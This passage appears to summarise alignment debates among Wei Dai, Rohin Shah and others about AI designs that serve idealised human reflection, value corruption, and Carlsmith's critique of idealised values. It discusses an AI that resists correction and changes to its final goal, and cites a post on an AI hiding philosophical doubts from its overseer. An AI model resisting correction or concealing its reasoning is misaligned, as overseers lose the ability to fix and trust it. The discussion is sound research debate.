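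Unlike a corrigible AI, this AI would resist correction. If the designers described the idealised people badly, it would mistake the pharmacist's honest attempt to fix the description for corruption. Suppose one in ten of her changes of mind is corrupt, and the AI detects all of those but also flags 38% of the honest ones, as Nik Khah's larger model did when nothing had changed. Out of 100 changes, it would flag 10 corrupt ones and about 34 honest ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but nobody could safely check it by asking the people it was meant to judge.

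### Can an idealised person go wrong?

Shah at first objected that he trusted real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from far away. He withdrew the objection after Christiano and Dai explained that the idealised people could choose their own experiences, but he noted that they might still avoid an experience that mattered, such as waterboarding.

Dai had raised a more general form of this worry. If the values people reach are partly selfish, idealised people may look after themselves rather than the real people they stand in for. A simulated pharmacist might ask for a more comfortable virtual village before turning to drug safety. Another participant, Vladimir Slepnev, pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that she is probably in a simulation, as she would be in Dai's example, and behave differently as a result.

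An AI might also have only a rough model of the person. One commenter noted that such a model could make worse decisions than the real human, and might stay sane for only an hour of continuous thought. It would be useful mainly because people could put it in surroundings where they couldn't put a real person. The commenter hoped that rough models in good surroundings could help build more accurate ones, so that the early errors wouldn't affect the final result. This would work only if the early models could recognise a better model.

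Hugh's values have little time to change during a few hours at a desk, but those hours may be far too few to settle a hard moral question. The idealised overseer is meant to have enough time, but in that time her values could move far from those of the person she started as.

### More than one possible endpoint

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the underlying idea that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Many people in his circles assume this, and he had leaned towards it himself, but he found three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

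Indeterminacy is the most direct problem for Dai's design. Suppose two copies of Hugh reflect for a century in equally safe surroundings. One happens to start with books about suffering and the other with books about freedom, and they end up with different values. The AI must then choose which of them to serve. It could ask a third idealised Hugh to decide, but his answer might also depend on what he read first. Using Hugh's present values to decide which kind of reflection is best brings back circularity, because the reflection was supposed to check those values.

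Carlsmith concludes that the view is poorly suited to providing an authoritative standard of value, at least without strong assumptions about how people's reflection would turn out. He keeps the more modest claims that people can make mistakes about how to achieve what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical versions of themselves. He also worries about passivity, because a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become, and at some point has to decide who to be.

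A commenter on the essay suggested treating the idealised standard as a placeholder until people better understand the nature of morality. Nobody now defines mathematical truth as whatever an idealised mathematician would believe, but that definition might have been useful when people were more confused about mathematics. It seems reasonable to treat Dai's design the same way, except that an AI that resists changes to its final goal would make the placeholder permanent.

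The design doesn't need reflection to reach a single endpoint for every decision. If reflection from 1,000 different starting points always led to the conclusion that an action was wrong, the AI could avoid it without knowing which reflection was best. Where the conclusions differed, it could keep options open. This would probably protect people against gross corruption, since most ways of reflecting would presumably lead to rejecting the idea that dispensing errors don't matter. It would help much less with Dai's sentient creatures in a computer game, where the conclusions might differ and leaving the game running has its own downsides.

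### Could people leave this for later?

Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (February 2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and lists ways AI could still turn out well. For example, people might answer the questions in advance, or solve metaphilosophy and program the solution into an AI. They could also build a corrigible AI and work out the philosophy later with its help.

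Dai objected that the last approach works only if the overseers care about getting philosophy right and nothing corrupts their values in the meantime. He had seen no plausible way to prevent such corruption without first solving hard philosophical problems. Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption, but thought strategy and policy might deal with it.

Shah also asked whether the same objection would defeat the other approaches. Dai thought it would not, because an AI that understood metaphilosophy or used the hybrid design could reverse the corruption once it was powerful enough. Shah replied that a corrigible AI and its overseer could work on metaphilosophy or build a hybrid together, and that this should only get easier as AI improved.

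Dai gave two reasons for starting sooner. Metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, he expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. He also thought that any corruption before the switch to a hybrid design would probably be permanent.

The second reason depends on how the switch happens. Somebody has to approve it, and a corrupt overseer may see no need for it. The designers also have to choose whose reflection to simulate. If they start from the overseer as she is by then, the simulation starts with her corruption, and she may or may not reason her way out of it. A written record from her first day would give them an earlier starting point, but a later overseer could refuse to use it, and it couldn't undo anything she had already done.

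The length of the delay also matters, because a small yearly risk of corruption can add up. For example, if an overseer has a 2% chance of serious corruption each year, the chance over 20 years is about 33%. The 2% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly risk.

Shah questioned whether philosophy would fall behind. He expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, since its development would resemble theirs. He added that people are barely capable of philosophy, which might leave more room for improvement, and that the internet has plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. Dai answered that science has even more writing, and experiments to correct mistakes. He accepted that AI might become good at philosophy for the same unknown reason that people did, but thought it risky to rely on this. He argued that without understanding metaphilosophy, people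 wouldn't know whether the AI was helping or misleading them. Shah called this a strong argument.

Shah offered one historical reason for optimism. Over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has pushed people into situations their values can't handle. But he acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had become corrupt along the way, we would have inherited those values and would still think things had improved.

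*A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* raises a different, more recent doubt about waiting for AI to help. The post argues that training an AI to be certain that it should align with people may lead it to suppress philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on this, or to hide its doubts. It also describes a similar conflict between philosophical competence and corrigibility. If so, the AI that is safest to ask about philosophy may also be the least able to tell its overseer that she is wrong.
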